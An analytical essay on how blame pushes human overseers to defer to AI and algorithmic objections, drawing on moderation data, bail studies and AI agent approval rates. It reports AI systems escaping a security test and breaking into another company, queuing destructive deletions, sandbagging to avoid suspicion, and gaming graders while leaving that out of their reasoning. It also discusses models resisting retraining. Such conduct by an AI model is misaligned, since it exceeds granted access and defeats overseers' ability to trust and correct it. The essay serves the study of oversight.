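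Google acted on 97.5 per cent of takedown requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. If that rate applied to the web search sample, Google must have honoured at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak that automation had made meaningful human review difficult or impossible. Some of this compliance may therefore have come from the volume of requests rather than from fear in any particular case.

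Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Urban and colleagues' sample consists mostly of notices sent to Google. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that their funders, including Google, had no influence on the research. A questionable request may turn out to be valid, but the researchers may also have missed some bad requests, because they generally gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the material had disappeared.

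Test notices avoid some of these problems because the researchers know that the material is lawful. A survey of research by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes a 2004 test in which a Dutch group posted an out-of-copyright nineteenth-century essay with ten internet providers and then sent false copyright complaints. Seven removed it. In a similar test, a British provider removed a text by John Stuart Mill without question, while an American one first asked the sender to declare a good-faith belief in the claim, under penalty of perjury. This second test covered only one provider from each country, but it suggests that a host may be less ready to comply when the law makes the sender take some risk too.

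Some groups of notices are more accurate. The Stanford survey also covers a study of requests to remove Israeli pages from Google's search results. Of the requests that actually concerned copyright, at least 88 per cent identified clear infringements, and only 5 per cent probably targeted lawful material. The survey's author, who once handled removals for Google, notes that many researchers in this field have an interest in protecting free expression, and that there is little data on hosts that wrongly leave material up.

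### What Germany's removal rates can show

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took effect in October 2017, threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to delete illegal content. But HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, points out that platforms faced no legal consequences for removing too much. Critics predicted that they would delete lawful posts to be safe.

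In the first half of 2018, Facebook acted on 21.2 per cent of the items reported under the law, YouTube on 27.1 per cent and Twitter on 10.8 per cent. The Counter Extremism Project (2019) concluded from such figures that the law had not led platforms to "take down, ask later". Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018) found that supporters and opponents of the law both took the first reports as confirming their views. HateAid, which campaigns against online hate, points to low removal rates in later reports. Twitter, for instance, removed 14.3 per cent of 829,370 reported items in the first half of 2022.

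These rates rule out the blanket compliance that four of the copyright services described. They don't show how many removals were wrong, because that depends on how many of the reported posts were illegal. Suppose users report 1,000 posts and the platform removes 212. If only 100 were illegal, it removed at least 112 lawful posts. If 400 were illegal, it left at least 188 illegal ones online. Platforms also made most removals under their own rules, not the law. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, argues that the platforms' reports are an unsuitable basis for developing this kind of regulation.

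The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* examined comments deleted from Facebook and YouTube. Its researchers collected about 1.28 million comments, of which 43,497 later disappeared. A Tech Policy Press article reports that 99.7 per cent of the deleted German comments on Facebook and 98.9 per cent on YouTube were legal, and suggests that the fines made platforms too cautious. But in Sweden, 94.6 per cent of deleted comments were legal on both platforms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's administrator or the commenter had deleted a comment. Many lawful comments, such as spam, also break a platform's own rules.

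To measure wrongful removals properly, researchers would need to see the deleted posts, know who deleted them and why, and have lawyers judge them in context. Platforms rarely publish all the information this requires. NetzDG's effects are also becoming harder to measure. Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law* states that the law has not applied to YouTube since August 2023 because the DSA takes precedence.

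### What the moderator has to lose

Article 6 concerns the company's liability, while the moderator who reviews a notice mainly risks a poor performance score or losing her job. These pressures can differ. A company that fears liability may tell its moderators to remove anything doubtful, and those who do are following policy rather than protecting themselves from blame. A company with little legal risk could still discipline moderators for disagreeing with its software.

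Moderators typically work through a queue of posts that users have reported or software has flagged. The screen may show which rule the software flagged a post under. Auditors later check a sample of each moderator's decisions. In 2019 The Verge reported that Facebook moderators employed by the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix had a target of 95 per cent accuracy and could lose their jobs over a few errors a week. The auditors there were people, so moderators were under pressure to agree with them, and not necessarily with the software.

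Needless stops are hard to see in bail courts and hospitals, but an audit like this can reveal them in content moderation. If auditors check removed posts as well as those left up, a needless removal can lower the moderator's score as much as a missed violation.

However, the effect depends on what the company uses as the reference answer. If it uses the software's label, the moderator loses a point every time she overrides the software, even when she is right. An independent auditor who never sees the label gives her no reason to defer. Now suppose the auditor does see it, and sides with the software 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If q is the chance that the software is wrong, the moderator's chance of a correct mark is

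- 0.6q + 0.05(1 − q) if she overrides it
- 0.4q + 0.95(1 − q) if she follows it

Overriding is better for her score only when q is above about 82 per cent. If the auditor judged both kinds of case equally well, the threshold would be 50 per cent. An auditor's automation bias can therefore make a moderator defer defensively even when she has no automation bias herself.

*Power Echoes*, a 2026 study of bias in moderation, cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. This could add to automation bias, with or without an audit.

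Most experiments with AI assistance have studied how it affects people's judgement. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), 893 participants wrote a note adding context to a social media post, then revised it after receiving feedback from an AI. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes. The feedback improved the notes, especially when it argued against them. An AI's objection can therefore help someone who has to engage with its reasons.

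*ComplLLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. Sometimes they had no AI assistance, sometimes they saw only a "toxic" or "not toxic" label, and sometimes they saw a short explanation with an excerpt. Researchers could combine this design with the test proposed for radiologists by telling half of the participants that a supervisor would see every label they rejected.

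### Making wrongful removal costly

The DSA also discourages hosts from removing too much. Under Article 17, a host that restricts a post must usually give the user a specific explanation, including the rule or law it relied on, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, apart from the smallest, must also send these statements to a public database. This duty applies when the host removes something, whereas the Home Office requires caseworkers to give reasons when they reject a recommendation. But if a platform can generate the statements automatically, the duty may take too little effort to change its decisions.

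Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. They can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. If the user wins there, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, while a user who loses normally doesn't have to repay the platform's costs.

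Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a similar idea in an experiment described in the Stanford survey. People whose material had been removed could pay a deposit to challenge the decision before an independent body. If they won, they got the deposit back and the platform paid. This discouraged blanket removal and significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Like the balancing blame in the earlier model, the platform's payment penalizes needless stops as well.

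Appeals may be rare, however. In the earlier example, the host earned €0.10 from a post and removed it if the chance that it was illegal was above one in 10,000. Suppose one in 1,000 users whose lawful posts the host removes takes the case to a dispute body and wins, and each such case costs the host €100. The average cost of a wrongful removal then rises by only €0.10, and the host's threshold rises to about one in 5,000.

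Appeal rates vary. Urban and colleagues found that people rarely used the American procedure for contesting a copyright notice. In a survey of 1,296 people by Jon Penney, only 34 per cent said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken. But in a 2020 French government survey, 58 per cent of people whose uploads had been blocked had challenged the most recent block, and 56 per cent of those challenges succeeded, so about a third of the blocked users got their material back. As with the insurer's denials, the blocks that went unchallenged may have been mistaken less often.

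Recent European figures have the same limitation. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. That total includes removing too much and too little, so it doesn't show which error is more common. It also covers only disputes that users brought, so it can't give an error rate for all moderation. The DSA requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, which should at least make their reversal rates comparable. The European Commission held a workshop on these reports with the largest platforms on 2 December 2026.

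Meta has four months from 30 November to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. The net effect on removals is hard to predict, since easier reporting will probably bring more notices, while easier appeals give Meta more reason to avoid wrongful removals.

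The DSA also requires platforms to warn people who often send manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a time. "Trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices get priority, can lose that status if they send too many inaccurate ones. These rules limit the kind of excessive warning that made banks' reports less useful. But a notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see the problem without substantive analysis, so someone who sends plausible but wrong notices risks little. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) discusses using language models to help people report illegal content. Such tools could make honest notices clearer but also make wrong ones more convincing.

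Appeals can also affect a moderator if her employer counts reversals in her score. Under the DSA, a post's author can complain about its removal, and the person who sent a notice can complain about a decision to leave the post up. The moderator could therefore lose points for either kind of mistake, although how many she lost for each would depend on how often each side complained.

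## Advanced AI systems: when deference weakens oversight and when it is right

The fourth premise, that defensive deference makes oversight worse, holds only if the overrides it prevents would have improved decisions on balance.

### How good judges' overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how accurate bail judges are when they override an algorithm. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A risk tool recommended releasing about 84 per cent of the defendants and detaining the rest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

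The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, even if she judges risk perfectly, so counting the overrides that ended badly would be misleading.

1. They took the judge's release rate, say 80 per cent, and the rate of misconduct among the people she released.
2. They picked the 80 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm scored as least risky.
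3. They estimated how often that group would have committed misconduct if released. Some of the group were in jail, so nobody could observe this directly. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release the whole group.
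4. They subtracted the algorithm's estimated rate from the judge's.

A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient will match it on this measure. To beat it, she must be better at telling which defendants are risky.

The judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The margins of error are considerable, especially for the 69 per cent.

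The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. By that estimate, roughly 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released, though the 9 per cent figure is very imprecise.

So in this city, discouraging overrides in both directions would probably have improved the average judge's decisions. A recorded objection to release, however, discourages only lenient overrides and would put more people in jail. The study held release rates constant, so it doesn't show whether jailing more people would have been an improvement.

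The judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A radiologist with the patient's earlier scans is more likely to have information that an algorithm lacks.

### Why a uniform penalty stops the good overrides too

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar kinds of defendants. They differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to become harsher after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

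Suppose a court has ten judges who each override an algorithm's decisions 100 times. Nine of them each improve the decision in 40 cases and make it worse in 60. The tenth improves it in 70 cases and makes it worse in 30.

| Who overrides | Decisions improved minus decisions made worse |
|---|---|
| All ten judges, freely | −140 |
| All ten, half as often because of a penalty | −70 |
| Nobody | 0 |
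| Only the best judge | +40 |

A penalty that affects every judge equally reduces the damage, but at best the court only matches the algorithm alone, and only the case in the last row does better than the algorithm.

How much the threat of blame for a harmful override deters a judge depends on how likely she thinks harm is, so it would deter the worse judges more if they were less sure of themselves. A judge who wrongly estimates the chance of harm at 5 per cent is as willing to take the risk as one whose estimate of 5 per cent is correct. Both groups overrode equally often, so the worse judges probably weren't much less confident.

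The court also couldn't easily exempt its best judges. Their performance was fairly stable over time, but the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict who would do well, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

### When it makes sense to follow an AI

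The bail results appear to support a simple rule: follow whoever has the better record. Philosophers call a strong version of this rule preemptionism. It holds that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, because mixing in your weaker judgement will only make you less accurate.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this rule for AI and argues that its output should be one reason among others, although often a very strong one. On this view, people should follow a system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true:

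- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

The last exception covers a radiologist who knows that an older scan shows the same bright line. But it would also have covered many of the weaker judges. They gave too much weight to facts that the algorithm ignored, such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Extra evidence justifies an override only if it predicts the outcome, and overseers can learn whether it does only if somebody tells them how their overrides turned out.

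### How often people approve what an AI agent asks to do

AI agents can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as answer questions. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before each risky step. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

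Most of Claude Code's requests for approval are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that users also approve them out of habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are much less compliant when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of these plans.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in a permission request. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

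An automated check that uses AI to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

If the check had objected to a command in this test, deferring to it would clearly have been right. The result may not carry over fully to a programmer's own project, where she might know that the database an agent wants to delete is a spare copy. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check stops commands needlessly. Anthropic ran the test and also sells the product.

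Nobody threatened the testers with blame, so these figures concern habit and automation bias, not defensive deference. They suggest that people judge an occasional large decision more carefully than one of many small ones. Overseers might therefore think more carefully about objections from an AI that rarely objects than about requests from one that constantly asks permission.

### What developers tell their models about disagreement

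*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published rules for how its model Claude should behave, allows Claude to raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline a task. Claude should preferably do so before starting, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that is finished or never started. It may disagree strongly and act as a "conscientious objector", but it may not lie, sabotage work or escape supervision to get its way. If people with the authority to pause Claude decide to do so, it may object but must not resist. Anthropic also commits to trying to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement with the company.

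OpenAI puts more emphasis on whose instructions count. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" and acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the document. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority, and that the model should follow the ones that apply even when some people would disagree with the result.

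Both sets of rules leave the final decision to people, but they can't make people exercise their own judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to defer to human judgement until people can verify its values. If an overseer then follows Claude's objection because she is afraid to overrule it on the record, Claude's view prevails even though Claude has obeyed every rule.

### The case for keeping a model's objections

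The strongest reason to keep these objections is that AI agents may replace the employees who would have objected. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The quickest way to make the simulation finish may be to remove the diagnostic that shows something is wrong.

Now suppose a manager orders the agent to remove it. A human scientist might have refused, sent a worried email, or testified later. If the agent's objection disappears when the session ends, the manager can claim that nobody raised the problem. Anthropic makes the related point that abuses of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

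Recording an objection may also give a model an acceptable alternative to refusing outright or working around its instructions. This is a reasonable hope, but the developers' guidance only describes how they want models to behave. It isn't evidence that letting models record objections makes them less likely to resist secretly.

Some systems already stop or question actions before they cause harm. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, so one AI process was objecting to another's action. DeBardeleben recommends this kind of separation, arguing that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it.

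However, he also points out that an AI has no career or professional standing to lose. Unlike a colleague, who loses credibility by repeatedly raising false alarms, the AI loses nothing by objecting needlessly. Giving it a personal stake could make matters worse, because a system that wanted to protect its position might hide its faults or resist being shut down.

### How an objection can become a veto

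Some objections are vetoes by design. Claude Code's automated check has "hard denies", categories of action it should never approve, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who disagrees must leave automatic mode or run the command herself. She can do either in moments, so the veto is fairly weak.

A veto can also develop without anyone intending it. In the earlier model, enough paperwork stops an overseer from overriding at all, and enough blame stops her unless she is certain. The evidence comes from mock jurors, judges and caseworkers, so applying it to advanced AI is an inference.

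The reasons attached to an objection may not help the overseer much. Lange points out that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt as human experts do, which makes their errors harder to notice. Their written reasoning can also be incomplete. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model on tasks where the model could try to please whatever was scoring it. It did so in 39 to 42 per cent of cases, but its reasoning mentioned the scorer in only 30 to 32 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of all cases, the model tried to please the scorer and its reasoning didn't mention it. The reasons given for an objection could be incomplete in the same way, although the test looked at actions rather than objections.

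Copies of one model can also share an error, and Anthropic warns that Claude's mistakes may be duplicated across conversations. If five independent reviewers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Five copies of a model that all make the same mistakes will be wrong together in 10 per cent of cases, so their agreement is no more reliable than one copy's judgment. An overseer who reads five matching objections in the record may still feel much more exposed to blame than if there were only one.

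A developer can easily spot a shared error if forty engineers reject the same AI objection in one week, but not if they all defer because each is afraid of being the only one on record as rejecting it.

### Could training teach a model to object for show?

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a grader, often an automated one. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Ordinary tests can't easily show which of these it has learned, because a good grader usually rewards what the developers want.

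In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by further training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run.

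| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a capable model may suspect a test if its instructions mention a grader's preference. The training run didn't include safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

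The experiment gives a reason to worry about objections, although it didn't involve any. If a grader punishes a missed danger more than a needless warning, a model could learn to object too often, just as banks file too many reports when they are fined only for failing to file. If the grader prefers smooth cooperation, the model could learn not to object. In both cases, the record would reflect the grader's preferences more than the risk. Researchers could test this with the same method by telling one copy of the model that graders reward objections and the other that they reward compliance, then counting how often each objects to the same decisions.

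At least one model has already adjusted its work to how a reviewer might see it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Who feels responsible when little choice is left

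An objection that works as a veto could also change how responsible overseers feel. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants felt less responsible for a crash only when they had just one available action.

The result suggests that an overseer facing an objection will still feel responsible, since she formally has two options. But participants given a single action also had a second option, because they could refuse it. They seldom did, and across the whole experiment people rejected every available action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Refusing couldn't save the drone, so it wasn't much of a choice. An overseer who could override an objection only by risking her job may also feel that she has one option, although nobody tested that.

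Restricting participants to one action also improved their decisions in the earlier rounds, because the simulated AI always left the correct action available. Participants with two actions did no better than those with six. In this task, the restriction improved safety only when it removed the choice that made people feel responsible. The participants were mostly inexperienced and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might react differently.

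An AI agent may take too many actions for anyone to choose among them individually. In July 2026, an agent escaped from an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions. Looking at each for ten seconds would take a person about 49 hours.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people do much of their oversight before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. She sets its rules and limits and specifies when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises the rules. An objection could be one of the events that bring a decision back to her.

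Some argue that an overseer remains answerable for the results even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable here means owing people an explanation, not necessarily deserving blame. If she owes an explanation whether she follows an AI's objection or overrides it, deferring to it protects her less. The law may still treat following and overriding an objection differently.

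### When the AI's own aims are in question

Deference becomes easier to defend as AI improves. If a system is right in 98 of every 100 disagreements, an overseer who always defers to it will be wrong in only two, and few people could do better by choosing which objections to reject. This argument seems correct for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a command will delete a live database. With a system this accurate, even an overseer who defers out of fear would usually make the right decision on such questions.

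But overseers make value judgments as well as predictions. In the head-scan example, a better AI could give the radiologist a better estimate of the chance of a bleed, but it couldn't establish that missing a bleed is four times as bad as a needless scan. OpenAI likewise argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. An objection usually combines an estimate with a trade-off, and an overseer can accept the estimate while rejecting the trade-off.

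The reply is weakest when people are checking the AI itself. Suppose a model makes 10,000 objections. Of these, 9,990 concern ordinary work, and 98 per cent of them are right. The other ten are objections to being monitored, retrained or paused, and half of them are right. The model's overall accuracy is still 97.95 per cent, but people can learn almost nothing from that figure about the ten cases in which the model's aims matter most.

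A model's objection to being retrained can be a warning sign. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has bad aims, and they plan to retrain it. If a model with good aims would object 20 per cent of the time and one with bad aims 80 per cent, an objection raises that chance to 31 per cent. Nobody knows the true rates, and if they were equal, the objection would provide no evidence about the model's aims. The developers should still check any factual claims in the objection, such as a claimed error in the training data, but they can't rely on the model's word that its values are sound.

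Greater capability doesn't correct a wrong objective. DeBardeleben notes that a system with the wrong objective can use better predictions to find cleaner shortcuts. It could presumably also write more convincing objections.

Anthropic's argument for keeping people in control compares four possibilities.

| | Model accepts correction | Model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
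| Bad values | People can prevent a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

The argument is about how the model should behave, but it also depends on the overseers. A model with bad values that accepts correction is safe only if somebody is willing to correct it. If everyone treats its objections as final, it becomes as dangerous as a model with bad values that resists correction.

Anthropic concedes that a model that always submitted to control would also be dangerous, because its safety would depend entirely on the intentions of the people in charge. A recorded objection is most useful when the overseer is reckless, but it may also discourage a careful overseer from overruling an AI they have good reason to distrust.

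Fear of blame could weaken oversight further, because leaving the AI alone may look like the cautious option. Suppose an agent runs a company's payments. A monitor flags some odd transfers, and an engineer considers pausing the agent, which objects that the transfers are legitimate and that a pause will delay everyone's wages. If she pauses it and the wages are late, the record will show that she overrode its objection, whereas if she leaves it running and it is diverting money, the loss may go unnoticed for months. She can check the payroll date herself, but she can't treat the agent's assurance as evidence that the transfers are legitimate.

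## Ways to record objections without penalising the overseer

An organisation could stop overseers from fearing recorded objections by deleting them, as many radiologists did with the marks from older mammogram software, but it would then struggle to investigate harm. If it keeps them, it can change what the record contains, when the AI objects, how reviewers judge decisions and who pays for mistakes. The evidence for most of these remedies is indirect, and some could make overseers more likely to defer to the AI to avoid blame.

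### Record agreements as well as overrides

A log of overrides records only the cases where the overseer contradicted the AI. If she follows a wrong objection and a patient misses a treatment, the mistake won't appear in the log. Logging agreements in the same form would mean that following the AI protects her less from blame, so this remedy acts on the first premise, the blame asymmetry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to its effect. A hospital that kept such a chain would also have the results of its needless scans. Storage is cheap, but following up thousands of uneventful decisions takes staff time.

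Requiring a reason whether overseers follow or override an objection targets the third premise, that overseers change their decisions. Deferring would no longer save them paperwork. But a radiologist who reads 60 scans in a shift would spend an hour writing reasons if each took a minute. The hospital could instead ask for a reason only when her own reading differs from the AI's, whichever reading she then chooses. If they differ on five scans, the reasons take five minutes.

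For this to work, the radiologist must record her reading before she sees the AI's. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan alone. An early reading also means that deferring to the AI protects her less from blame, because the file will show if she abandoned a correct reading for a wrong one. However, recording it takes extra time, and some people may defend their first reading simply because it is on file. Someone supervising an AI agent that acts within seconds may have no time to form a view.

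Storing the AI's error rate with each objection also acts on the first premise, since mock jurors in the brain-bleed case blamed the radiologist less when they knew the error rate. In one version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the extra blame for a harmful override is proportional to the probability of harm that the AI gave. If overriding a 100 per cent warning would bring extra blame of 5, overriding a 90 per cent warning brings 4.5 and overriding a 15 per cent warning brings 0.75. The overseer's threshold, which is 20 per cent with no extra blame, falls to 10.5 per cent for the 90 per cent warning but only to 17.4 per cent for the 15 per cent warning, so the weak warning distorts her decision much less. Reviewers can scale blame in this way only if the record includes the probability.

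Somebody must keep the error rates up to date. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes post-release monitoring that adds burdens regardless of the product's actual risk.

### A sample log entry

For the head scan, an entry that follows these rules could look like this.

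| Field | Entry | Kept in |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before the AI's mark | No bleed | Clinical record |
| AI's mark | Possible bleed near the skull, 40% probability | Clinical record |
| AI's results on similar scans | 82 of its last 200 marks at this level were bleeds; it missed 25 bleeds in 5,000 all-clears | Clinical record |
| Decision at 02:21 | Signed the normal report | Clinical record |
| Reason | The same bright line appears on a 2024 scan, which the AI did not have | Clinical record |
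| Radiologist's estimate of the chance of a bleed | 3% before the mark, 6% after | Safety file |
| Result after 30 days | Hidden from the reviewer until she has judged the decision | Safety file and clinical record |

If the radiologist had ordered a repeat scan, she would have filled in the same fields. Whichever she chose, a reviewer would then answer one question: "Given only what the radiologist could have known at 02:21, would a careful colleague have found this decision reasonable?"

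The estimates are kept in a separate safety file because people would otherwise adjust them. If a radiologist expected her manager to read her estimates, she might write 25 per cent to justify a scan she ordered out of fear.

### Make the AI object less often

The AI's designers can also act on the third premise by reducing the number of decisions in which blame plays a part. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess show that an AI should generally use a different cut-off for giving advice than for making the decision.

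In their earlier example, harm occurs if the AI's clue and the overseer's clue add up to at least 1. With the losses assigned earlier, an AI deciding alone should stop whenever its clue is above 0.2. An AI advising the overseer should object only when its clue is above 0.5, because the overseer has the other clue. The table applies their formulas to the same losses. The average loss with no AI is 0.400.

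| AI's policy | Cases with an objection | Average loss, no extra blame | Average loss, extra blame of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects whenever it would stop if deciding alone | 80% | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Objects when its clue is above 0.5 | 50% | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| Objects above 0.68 and displays "don't know" between 0.34 and 0.68 | 32% | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Objects above 0.68 and otherwise displays nothing | 32% | 0.226 | 0.228 |

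McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that, under certain conditions, an AI should object less often when overriding its objections brings extra blame. In this example, the best cut-off rises only from 0.5 to about 0.515, which recovers just 3 per cent of the damage done by the blame. Raising the cut-off helps much more if the system currently objects whenever it would have stopped by itself.

A "don't know" output helps because the overseer learns that the AI's clue is in the middle of the range, and she can decide either way without contradicting the AI. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the added information, since the loss falls by almost as much when there is no extra blame.

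A designer could easily lose this benefit, as the last row shows. There, the screen is blank both when the AI is unsure and when it thinks the case is safe, so the overseer can't tell the two apart. The AI objects as often as in the row above, but the average loss is higher than if it had objected in half of all cases. A system that doesn't object when unsure therefore needs to display that it is unsure.

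Systems that issue warnings only above a confidence threshold are feasible. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 proposal by Shashikumar and colleagues, who suggested training a sepsis-prediction algorithm to return "I don't know". The main drawback of a higher threshold is that some harms will happen without a warning, and the manufacturer may then be sued because its software didn't give one.

### What withholding a risk score loses

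Many systems give a risk score instead of a recommendation. An overseer may still treat a high score as an objection, so McLaughlin and Spiess consider hiding mid-range scores.

Their example uses different assumptions. The chance of harm is the average of the AI's score and the overseer's own clue, and a harm is only as bad as a needless stop, so the best choice is to stop when that chance is above 50 per cent. An overseer who sees the AI's score and faces no extra blame always makes the best choice. But if a harmful override of a score above 50 per cent brings extra blame twice as bad as the harm itself, she stops whenever the score is above 50 per cent, whatever her own clue is.

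The best response under their formulas is to hide scores between about 40 and 60 per cent. This covers 41 per cent of cases and removes about two thirds of the damage from the extra blame.

But hiding the score also makes some decisions worse. Suppose the AI's clue is 0.7, which gives a score of 60 per cent, and the overseer's clue is 0.4. The chance of harm is 55 per cent, so she should stop, but without the score she estimates 45 per cent and goes ahead. If a patient is harmed, the family may learn that the software had calculated a 60 per cent risk and the hospital had chosen not to show it to the doctor, which would be very hard to defend. When a doctor is deciding about a single patient, showing "don't know" when the system has little useful information seems much safer than hiding a score the doctor could have used.

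McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if a neutral output brings no extra blame, some policy does at least as well as either the human or the AI alone. The proof assumes that overseers weigh evidence correctly. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm, so silence from the algorithm in borderline cases could have led them to make more mistakes.

### Review decisions without knowing how they ended

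Judging the process behind a decision addresses the first premise, because it separates the decision's quality from its result. Reviewers find this hard when they know the result, as the experiment with fetal heart traces showed. McLaughlin and Spiess see a similar problem in how judges are evaluated. Evaluators are supposed to assess the reasoning in a judge's written opinions and ignore how the case turned out, but they often know more about the outcome than the judge did at the time.

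A hospital could mix the file of one missed bleed with nine similar files in which the AI's dismissed mark really was an artefact, and remove the outcomes from all ten. If reviewers can't pick out the harmful decision, it was probably no more careless than the others. This takes ten reviews instead of one, and reviewers may guess why they received the files. Their finding also wouldn't bind a court, which always knows that somebody was hurt.

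Sampling cases that went well addresses the second premise, that overseers anticipate blame. If only harm triggers a review, reviewers see only overrides that ended badly. Suppose a department makes 200 overrides a year and four cause harm. Reviewing 20 of the others at random would give managers a much fairer picture and give radiologists some experience of a reviewer agreeing with them.

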